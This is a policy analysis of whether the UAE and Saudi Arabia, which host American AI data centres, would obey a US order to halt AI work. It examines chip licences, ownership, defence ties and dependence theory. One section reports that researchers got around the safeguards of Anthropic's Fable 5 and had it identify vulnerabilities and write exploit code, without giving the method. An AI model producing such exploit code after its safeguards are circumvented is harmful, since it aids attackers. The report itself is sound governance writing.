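# Would dependence on US protection and chips make Gulf states obey a US order to halt AI?

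## American AI data centres in the Gulf and the defence ties around them

Two Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, plan to host some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States. American companies design the chips for these sites and will use much of the capacity, and the US government controls the chips' export. Both states also rely on the United States for their defence. An AI crisis is a situation in which the US government judges that some AI training or operation must stop at once to prevent grave harm. The government might then issue a halt order, a demand that a company or another government stop specified AI work. One view is that both Gulf states depend too heavily on the United States to refuse such an order.

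### Chips, clusters and gigawatts

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Neural networks mostly need the same simple arithmetic done on many numbers at once, and an accelerator does this far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Nvidia, the American market leader, makes the Blackwell series, including the GB300, which appears throughout the Gulf deals. AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon, also American, make competing chips.

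Developers train a leading model on a cluster of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, because no single chip can do it alone. They divide the model and its training data among the chips, which exchange results for weeks or months. The same chips can later run the finished model for users. Running a model is easy to split among small sites, but frontier training needs very fast links between a great many chips, so it tends to happen at a few enormous sites.

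The industry measures data centres in watts because electricity is often the scarcest input. The 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington licensed for each country in 2025 would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts (MW), according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is ten times that, which SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, equates to the electricity use of roughly 700,000 homes. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW running in the spring of 2026 and 1.2 GW planned, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of American sites by the research group Epoch AI.

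The Gulf offers money, energy and speed. Its sovereign wealth funds can pay for projects that would strain most companies, and its rulers can put AI ahead of other claims on land and power without a long public debate. Geography also helps a little. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) notes that nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, and gives this as a reason for American cloud companies to serve customers from there.

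The UAE's speed advantage is smaller than its reputation suggests. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to Just Security. The same analysis then adds wartime costs: a six-month delay, ten percent more for construction other than the computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of half a percent of the capital spent. With these included, building in the UAE probably earns less than building in the United States.

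### Who builds, who owns and who uses

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls Abu Dhabi's AI company, G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026), *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. An American request about a G42 data centre would therefore go to someone who also advises the president on whether to grant it. MGX, a separate Abu Dhabi investor, puts Emirati money into AI projects, many of them abroad, including a large data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral.

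G42 leads the UAE–US AI Campus, a 5 GW project originally planned for a single ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. American companies are to help operate it, and the agreed customers are US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and other approved cloud providers. After the first chip licence, G42 (2025) described the first phase, Stargate UAE, as a 1 GW cluster it is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank as partners. In its directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI considers it likely that G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, a halt order could go either to G42, the Emirati owner of the building and chips, or to OpenAI, the American company using them.

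The division of chips across the rest of the campus is less clear. According to press reports at the time of the 2025 deals, the UAE would get up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies on the campus. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out that nobody had explained what role G42 would have in managing the chips it did not own. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors.

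Saudi Arabia has gone about it differently. Its company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and dates only from May 2025. Where the UAE has one flagship, Humain has many partners and suppliers:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, plans a data centre of at least 500 MW with Humain. The stated purpose includes training future versions of its Grok models, according to Humain's announcement, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*.
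- AMD and Cisco have formed a joint venture with Humain and already have a first system serving customers, as reported in Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).
- Amazon will supply capacity with both its own chips and Nvidia's, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).
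- Together AI, a cloud company in San Francisco, plans a new site with Humain, as Gad (2026), in *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom*, reported.
- Qualcomm supplies accelerators on which the software company Adobe is to run some of its AI work, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

Of these projects, only xAI's is explicitly meant to train a leading American developer's next models. Most of the others would sell computing to businesses and ministries. An order to halt frontier training would therefore affect only a small part of Humain's list of projects, while an order to stop running a dangerous model could affect nearly all of it.

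### What is announced, licensed and running

The announced projects are very large, but only a small part of them is operating so far. The table lists the main projects as of autumn 2026. The Saudi rows partly overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

| Project | Announced capacity | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | First phase under construction | The Straits Times |
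| Stargate UAE (part of the campus) | 1 GW | 0 MW on 23 November; first 200 MW expected in December | Epoch AI |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW or more | Planned | *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First system live; up to 250 MW more from 2027 | Evertiq |
| Humain and Together AI | 250 MW | Planned | Gad |
| Humain and Amazon | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | Planned | Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology |

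Humain's work with Nvidia is the clearest example of the gap between planned and operating capacity. In May 2025 the two companies spoke of up to 500 MW over five years. Ismail's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW in operation by September 2026, with 35.1 MW planned by 2027. These figures exclude the AMD system. At the ratio of chips to megawatts given above, 1.1 MW is a few hundred chips, far too few to train a frontier model. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026) reported that in October the companies announced a further programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, to start in the last quarter of 2026, with the large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) said an unnamed American customer is to take 50 MW of that.

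Humain is going ahead with even larger long-term plans, for more than 6 GW of data centres in Saudi Arabia, and insists that the war has not delayed them, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The zero for Stargate UAE is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest high-resolution satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI extrapolates from that image to forecast 200 MW for December 2026, and Reuters also reported in September that the first 200 MW was due by the end of the year. Stargate is also not the only computing in the country. Amazon had data centres working in the UAE until Iranian strikes damaged two of them in March 2026. Still, Stargate's first phase would be a large step. Epoch AI puts it at the equivalent of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips,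 the usual yardstick, which is almost exactly what it credited to Abilene in the spring.

The announced data centres need US export licences for their chips before they can operate. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. These allowances were small compared with the plans. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW alone would take about 70,000 such chips, twice G42's allowance, though its American partners may bring chips under their own licences. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, some of them for sites in the United States.

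Chip deliveries lagged behind the licences. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, while G42 had only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026, as Just Security reported. Washington can therefore still withhold most of the chips that the two states are counting on, though that share will shrink with each delivery.

The war has also changed the design of the Emirati campus. Officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites around the country, and they are considering underground halls, air defences and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive military data. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The first phase will stay where it is, near Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war.

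### How the arrangement came about

- **2023:** The Biden administration began to require a US licence for sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
- **May 2025:** President Donald Trump toured the Gulf and announced the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus and a set of Saudi chip deals, days after his administration moved to scrap a planned worldwide rule on chip exports.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commerce Department approved the first large exports to G42 and Humain, a step that the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) places within a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy".
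- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces.
- **July 2026:** The Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favoured export category, with easier access to AI chips for approved entities, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), and left Saudi Arabia where it was.

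### What each side gets

The two monarchies get military protection from Washington, chips that no other supplier can yet match in quality and quantity, and somewhere to invest their oil money. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) lists American data centres, energy systems and chip factories among the UAE's investments. In return, the United States gets bases, capital, and customers for its technology companies. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to help pay for OpenAI's data centres in America. The July 2026 concession looks more lopsided, since Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia in exchange for it. Just Security suggested that Washington was partly rewarding a vocal supporter in the Iran war.

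Chips and defence are now linked, at least for the UAE. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the American export agency explicitly tied the July upgrade to the country's status as a US "Major Defense Partner". If the Emirati government were weighing a refusal, it would have to consider that a dispute over one data centre might affect its air defences. The US government would also have to consider its troops at Al Dhafra before making a threat.

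Dependence here means how much a state would lose, even with the best substitute, if another state withdrew what it supplies. By that measure, the UAE and Saudi Arabia both depend heavily on the United States. But a ruler deciding whether to obey a US order to halt AI work would have to guess how much of that loss would follow if he refused and how much he would avoid if he complied.

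## What a US halt order would ask of a Gulf government

A halt order can cover AI training, the running of finished models, or both. Stopping one training run costs the host state (the state where the data centre stands) fairly little if the chips can be used for other work, while shutting a whole campus leaves the entire investment idle. A complete order would also set a deadline and specify how Washington will check compliance and what would end the halt.

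A US halt order to the Emirati or Saudi government would legally be a request, because Washington cannot threaten a foreign monarchy with fines and prosecution as it can an American company. The request's force would come from whatever the United States might withhold.

### Who would receive the order

| Who receives the order | Example | What Washington needs from the host government |
|---|---|---|
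| A US company running its own chips | Amazon's own cloud data centres | Not to interfere |
| A state-backed local company | G42 or Humain | To let its own company obey |
| The host government | The UAE or Saudi Arabia | To make others stop, and to show that they have |

If the US ordered Amazon to stop running a model in its own Gulf data centres, the company would have strong reason to obey, because its executives, its money and most of its business are in the United States. Its engineers could probably stop the model from there. The host government would only have to let this happen, without barring Amazon's staff from the building, seizing the machines, or telling local employees to restart them. Washington might try to get the government to promise this in advance. Just Security described proposals for "data embassies", under which US jurisdiction would cover data stored in a Gulf data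 centre, but said it was unclear whether American officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would agree to it. Even with such an agreement, the host would control the police and the electricity supply.

If the US ordered G42 or Humain to halt, the company's government would decide whether it complied, because both companies answer to their countries' rulers. Besides its ties to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42 has significant backing from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, according to Alhurra. Managers at either company would be unlikely to stop a flagship project on Washington's word if their owners wanted it to continue.

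The US still has a reason to address a halt order to the company. A firm can announce a pause for technical or commercial reasons, so its government never has to say publicly that it gave way to a foreign power.

Washington's legal leverage over Humain and G42 also differs. Humain's chips came with security and reporting conditions, which Washington could cite in a halt order. The July 2026 export rule removed such conditions for new shipments to G42. Emirati officials have reportedly promised to make G42 mostly American-owned, and Just Security pointed out that this would restore some of that oversight if they keep the promise.

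Stargate UAE is a mixed case, because G42 probably owns the chips but OpenAI will use them. OpenAI could obey a halt order by withdrawing its model and engineers, but G42 would still have a very large working cluster, which it could offer to another customer or use for its own training.

Some orders need the host government's active help. Washington might want to stop every training run above a certain size, including runs at sites where no American firm has a role. It might also fear that a halted project will restart in another building, or want proof that the order was obeyed. Only the host government can send inspectors into any data centre in the country, compel a company to hand over its records, or cut off the power. Tools such as remote shutdown of chips and controls on American staff would reduce the need for this help, but Washington could not use them to find out what was happening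 inside a building it could not enter.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to take a leading AI model offline worldwide. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its users need it to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

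David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, which was that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find.

The binding order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military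 intelligence* (2026). The letter did not require Anthropic to switch anything off, and American users could have kept their access. But the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

Anthropic complied with the directive but openly disagreed with it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the flaw.

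### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second, under the department's regulations, lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

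This kind of notice, known as an "is informed" letter, is useful when the department needs to act quickly. It is private, takes effect at once, and needs no public rulemaking. The department had sent such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

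The department's power was weakest over the use of a model over the internet, which may not count as an export. Mayer Brown noted that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

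Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The department could reply that access gives away the technology because a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. The essay answers this well: engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing the program to a foreigner as an export.

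These doubts did not slow the shutdown. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the department what evidence it had and what would lead it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The models had been off for eleven days when an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### How access returned

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, which the company described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. He kept the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access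 to Fable 5 the next day.

By then the company had made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded access to new models before release, dedicated staff, and computing power for joint research. Two weeks after Anthropic turned down a government request, its main competitor, OpenAI, acted as if it had learned from Anthropic's experience. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

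### How other governments reacted

Other governments complained and asked for access. The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the US were "quite annoyed and upset". Several delegations spoke to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to check their systems.

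Observers disagree about what the episode meant for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, concluded that the United States can withdraw access to frontier AI within days, regardless of alliances. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argued that the order probably reflected a security problem in need of better governance, and warned against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but a government that depends on an American model loses access either way.

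### What the case means for the Gulf

tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reported that users in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost the two models along with everyone else. Washington did not need agreement from the UAE or anyone else outside Anthropic. An order can therefore take effect in a foreign country within hours through an American company alone, even when the company thinks the order is mistaken and its legal basis is doubtful. This is good evidence of how orders to American companies running their own chips in the Gulf would work.

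The cutoff of Anthropic's foreign users is much weaker evidence about G42 and Humain. Those users reached Anthropic's models only through a connection that an American company could close from the United States. If a developer installs a model in an Abu Dhabi data centre, a full copy of the weights is in the building, on chips that an Emirati company may own. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control law, so the US government would have a firmer legal basis for stopping their shipment to Abu Dhabi than it had for cutting off Anthropic's users. But a shipment ban doesn't affect a copy that has already arrived, which someone with control of the machines would have to turn off.

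Another difference is that most technicians at a Gulf data centre are probably foreign persons under US law, so an order worded like Lutnick's would bar them from the model they were supposed to shut down. The June order also covered only the use of two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to abandon a training run, which would have meant losing months of work and perhaps falling behind OpenAI and Google.

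### Five ways a host can respond

A host government that learns of a halt order has five broad options:

- Prompt compliance: the specified work stops by the deadline and stays stopped, and the host allows whatever checks the order requires.
- Delay and bargaining: the host does not refuse, but the work runs past the deadline while it asks for evidence, exemptions or compensation.
- Covert continuation: the host agrees to stop and secretly carries on part of the work.
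- Open refusal: the host declares that the work will go on.
- Seizure of the site: the host takes control of the chips, the building or the model from the American company that was running them.

The easiest response for the host government depends on who runs the chips. If Amazon runs the data centre, the government can comply by doing nothing, because Amazon will stop by itself. To keep the work going, the government would have to seize the site or force the staff to carry on. At a data centre run by G42 or Humain, the work continues unless the government steps in. A hesitant or divided government would therefore probably end up complying at American-run data centres and delaying at locally run ones.

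When the chip deals were new, Just Security listed seizure among the Gulf states' options if AI became so strategically important that they felt they had to control it. A halt order during an AI crisis could be such a case.

A host can bargain and still comply promptly if it stops the work on time and then argues about when to restart. Anthropic negotiated for over two weeks, but it switched the models off first.

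### Two borderline cases

Suppose Washington orders Humain to end a particular training run, and Humain ends it and gives the chips to other customers. If the order covered only that run, this is prompt compliance, just as Anthropic complied while its older models kept running. If the order covered all training at the site and the other customers are also training models, Humain has not complied. It is refusing openly or bargaining if it admits this, and continuing covertly if it hides it.

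An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a training run had stopped, because the building draws electricity and gives off heat whatever the chips are computing. Developers also save copies of a model regularly during training in case of a breakdown, and anyone with the latest copy can resume the run later under another name or at another site. Obeying an order that names one run therefore costs the host little, but the order is easy to evade. Washington could ask for the saved copies to be sealed or deleted, or it could demand that every chip stop. Idle chips are easier to verify, but they cost the host far more, so it has more reason to resist.

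In the other case, the UAE receives an order with a 24-hour deadline and obeys it after ten days. This is delay and bargaining, even though the work eventually stopped. How much the delay matters depends on the danger. If a training run has sixty days left, stopping it after ten still prevents five-sixths of the remaining work. If it has five days left, the model is finished before the UAE obeys, and the delay does as much damage as a refusal. If a model is already attacking computer systems, even the 24 hours allowed might be too long. The order's deadline is therefore the best test of obedience, provided Washington sets it according to the danger.

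### What "ensures" means

The claim that dependence *ensures* obedience means that the UAE and Saudi Arabia would each comply promptly in every plausible crisis. A single realistic situation in which either government would delay, cheat or refuse is enough to disprove it. A history of mostly successful US demands could not prove this claim, but could support the much weaker one that dependence makes obedience *likely*, which allows for exceptions.

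Suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of obeying any given halt order, which most diplomats would consider excellent. If the cases are independent, it has only about a 59 percent chance of obeying five orders in a row, and two such governments have an 81 percent chance of both obeying in a single crisis. These odds are poor if one disobeyed order could lead to grave harm.

"Plausible" includes a crisis in which the host doubts the American evidence, because Anthropic had those doubts in June, but it excludes fantasies such as a crisis in which the United States no longer has a functioning government. Gulf rulers who received a letter like Lutnick's, with no details of the threat, might also remember that American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. They could reasonably ask whether Washington wanted the dangerous work to stop everywhere or only outside the United States.

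## The argument from dependence, premise by premise

A Gulf ruler might doubt Washington's evidence, or suspect it of favouring American companies, and still obey a halt order because refusing would cost too much. This is the argument from dependence, and it has five premises:

1. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would each lose heavily without American protection, chips and markets.
2. No other country could replace these in time.
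3. Washington would withdraw them from a state that defied a halt order.
4. The rulers of both states know this.
5. Nothing they could gain by defiance would outweigh the loss.

If all five are true, the argument goes, both states would comply.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Analysts and officials have defended parts of it in print, but they were writing about whether and on what terms to sell chips to the Gulf, not about ordering anyone to stop using them. Kody McKinley, a US Army special operations veteran, came closest to the whole argument in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). He wrote that Gulf data centres built to American rules create dependencies that give Washington "real veto power when security lines are crossed", though he called this leverage fragile. One of his examples is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, which came with G42 giving up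 its ties to the Chinese company Huawei. But G42 could stay in business after replacing a Chinese supplier with an American one, whereas a halt order might close the business.

### Support and doubts in print

The heavy loss is the least disputed part of the argument. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, a defence of the 2025 deals by the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that the deals would deepen the region's reliance on American hardware and software, provided Washington enforced tight security rules. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a Middle East Institute report, explained that this reliance matters so much to the rulers because they hope AI will sustain their countries' wealth and influence as oil brings in less of both. But Soliman separated chips from defence, describing the new relationship as "compute-for-alignment",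 in which the Gulf states commit to American technology and the United States takes on no new duty to defend them.

Writers disagree more about whether the Gulf states have an alternative to US chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* stated that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), who criticized the deals, similarly wrote in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that Beijing had no significantly better offer and that Washington had the leverage "for now". But in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin called China a viable alternative because it doesn't tightly restrict chip exports and leads in open-source AI models. Soliman also thought the Gulf states could pursue their ambitions through Beijing instead of Washington, though the route would be longer and more complicated.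 These views are compatible if China can support ordinary AI services but not a frontier training cluster.

The Trump administration's own defence of the deals is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Gulf has no substitute. David Sacks, while still the White House AI czar, argued that turning the Gulf states away would "drive them into the arms of China", according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. If China could replace what the US refused to sell, it could also replace some of what the US withdrew as punishment. China would probably need years to do so, but a chip embargo would also take years to do its full damage, because chips already installed in the host state would keep working.

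The argument assumes that Washington would carry out the threat. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) called the threat to cut off future export licences Washington's strongest tool for compliance, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. That still holds for Saudi Arabia, but for the UAE, Washington would first have to restore the restrictions it lifted in July 2026.

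Punishing a Gulf state would also do the United States some harm. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that revoking licences can be politically damaging and expensive, and happens only after the harm is done. The delay is a particular problem for a halt order, because a later embargo cannot undo a finished training run. American companies might also need the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's paper on the chip approvals argued that the United States must build more computing capacity with foreign partners to stay ahead of China, and named the Gulf as the main place to do it. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* warned that if American developers came to depend on Gulf energy, the Saudis and Emiratis would gain "immense long-term leverage".

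Washington may be less willing to punish Saudi Arabia than the UAE. Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42 came with demands to disentangle from China, which Saudi Arabia has so far avoided. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asked whether the size of the US-Saudi relationship makes such conditions politically harder to impose. If so, a threat against Saudi Arabia would be legally easier but politically harder to carry out than one against the UAE.

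There is good evidence that the rulers know they depend on Washington. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* reported that they hoped to secure American military support by becoming critical partners to American AI companies, and quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". But seeking more insurance suggests that they aren't sure of American protection, and Sacks said that the Gulf states worried the United States was turning away from them. So the rulers probably understand what they could lose, but they may also expect to lose some of it whatever they do.

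The claim that nothing could outweigh the loss has the least support, because the deals' defenders had no reason to ask what the Gulf states would give up by stopping. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite a report that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, is a "true believer" in the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every task). If he believed a training run in Abu Dhabi was about to produce it, he might value the last few weeks of that run more than years of chip deliveries.

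### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of pressure in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. A country that buys much of a small partner's exports, or supplies goods that the partner can't easily get elsewhere, can threaten to stop. If stopping would hurt the partner far more than the larger country, the partner has reason to keep the larger country happy. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". It can come from trade that nobody intended as a weapon, so Nvidia's chip sales to Humain can create it even though Nvidia sells for profit. The book had almost no readers at first, Eichengreen recalled in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but economists now treat it as the start of geoeconomics.

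Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned the idea into a general rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, whether they are people, groups or nations. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to get it. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance A could overcome, and he did not confine it to one subject. A state that depends on American air defence might therefore give way on AI. He also pointed out that power can be observed only when A demands something B doesn't want to do. Washington has not yet sent either Gulf government a halt order, so nobody has observed its power to enforce one.

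Emerson expected the weaker side to try to even things out, and he listed four ways to do it. All of them are open to the Gulf states:

- Want it less. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress applying AI over training new models, according to Just Security.
- Find other sources. MGX's Paris project with Mistral ties the UAE to a developer that is neither American nor Chinese.
- Make the stronger side need more in return. Chavez thought that Gulf money in American AI companies could "potentially invert leverage".
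- Close off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by joining with others. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could negotiate with American companies as a bloc, though they have bargained separately so far.

Hirschman came to a similar view in a 1978 article that criticised his own book. He argued that a dependent country tends to work hard to escape its dependence, while the dominant country has many other concerns.

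Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how much a country suffers from a disruption before it has changed its policies, from vulnerability, which is how much it still suffers after adjusting as well as it can. Dependence, meaning the loss that remains even with the best substitute, is close to vulnerability. But a halt order might give the host only a day to answer, and forms of American support differ greatly in how soon their loss would hurt. An end to US chip shipments would barely affect a working data centre for months, while the withdrawal of American help with air defence during an Iranian attack could lead to deaths that night.

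Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) explained why some states can do this to almost anyone. Global networks for money and data tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Iran is the usual example. Geopolx's explainer on the theory, also titled *Weaponized Interdependence*, described how Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, so Iran could no longer collect its oil money in the normal way. This helped bring Tehran to the nuclear talks.

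Anthropic's foreign users depended on a hub of this kind in June 2026, but a working Gulf data centre mostly doesn't. Unlike a bank that needs SWIFT for its next payment, a data centre can train for another day without a new delivery of chips. The US can block future shipments, but that gives it little control over chips already installed.

### An objection from bargaining theory

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) challenged Hirschman directly, using bargaining theory to show that a more dependent state need not make political concessions. When two countries divide the gains from trade, the needier one already accepts a worse price. To get a political favour as well, the stronger country must offer something extra, such as a better price, and both must prefer that exchange to bargaining over money alone. Their preference does not depend on which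 country is needier. The article even implied that a large country already getting the most it can from its trade cannot also use that trade to gain political influence.

The objection suggests that Washington's lopsided concession to the UAE in July 2026 could give the US leverage. In the bargaining model, a stronger state that grants generous terms can later threaten to make them less generous.

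The model assumes that both sides know everything relevant and can settle all the terms together. A halt order, however, would come as a surprise, after the UAE had built its data centers and paid for its chips on the understanding that it could use them. Washington might well get its way by threatening to break that arrangement. But the article is right that the size of the loss doesn't by itself determine whether the host complies, because the host will also consider what it gets in return.

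### Why a threat needs a promise

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A halt order is compellence because the host must stop work that is already under way. Schelling argued that such a threat has to come with an assurance, a credible promise that a state which complies will escape the punishment. If a gunman says "stop or I'll shoot", his victim has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway.

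Iran's later experience shows how such a promise can fail. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Saudi Arabia and the UAE welcomed the withdrawal, but they could still conclude from it that one president's promise doesn't bind the next.

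The five premises include no assurance that American support would continue if a state obeyed. The argument is based on comparing what the state would gain by defiance with everything it would lose if that support ended. But a ruler should count that loss only to the extent that refusing makes it more likely.

### A test for compliance

Suppose the host must either stop the work or openly continue, and measure everything on one scale of benefit and harm to its government:

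- V is what the host gains by continuing.
- D is the danger to the host itself from continuing, such as an AI system that attacks its own networks.
- L is its dependence, the loss if American support ends.
- p is the chance that it loses the support after defying the order.
- c is the chance that it loses the support even after complying.

Count stopping with American support intact as zero. A host that complies then has an expected loss of c × L. A host that defies gains V − D and has an expected loss of p × L, so on average it ends up with V − D − p × L. Compliance is the better choice when this is lower than −c × L, or, rearranged, when

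**V − D < (p − c) × L**

The left side is the host's net gain from continuing. The right side is the leverage, which includes only the US support the host would lose by refusing.

As an example with made-up numbers, let L be 100, p be 0.5 and c be 0.1, so that leverage is 40. If continuing is worth 30 to the host and the danger to itself is 10, its net gain from continuing is 20. This is less than the leverage, so the host should comply. On average, it ends up at −10 if it complies and −30 if it defies the order.

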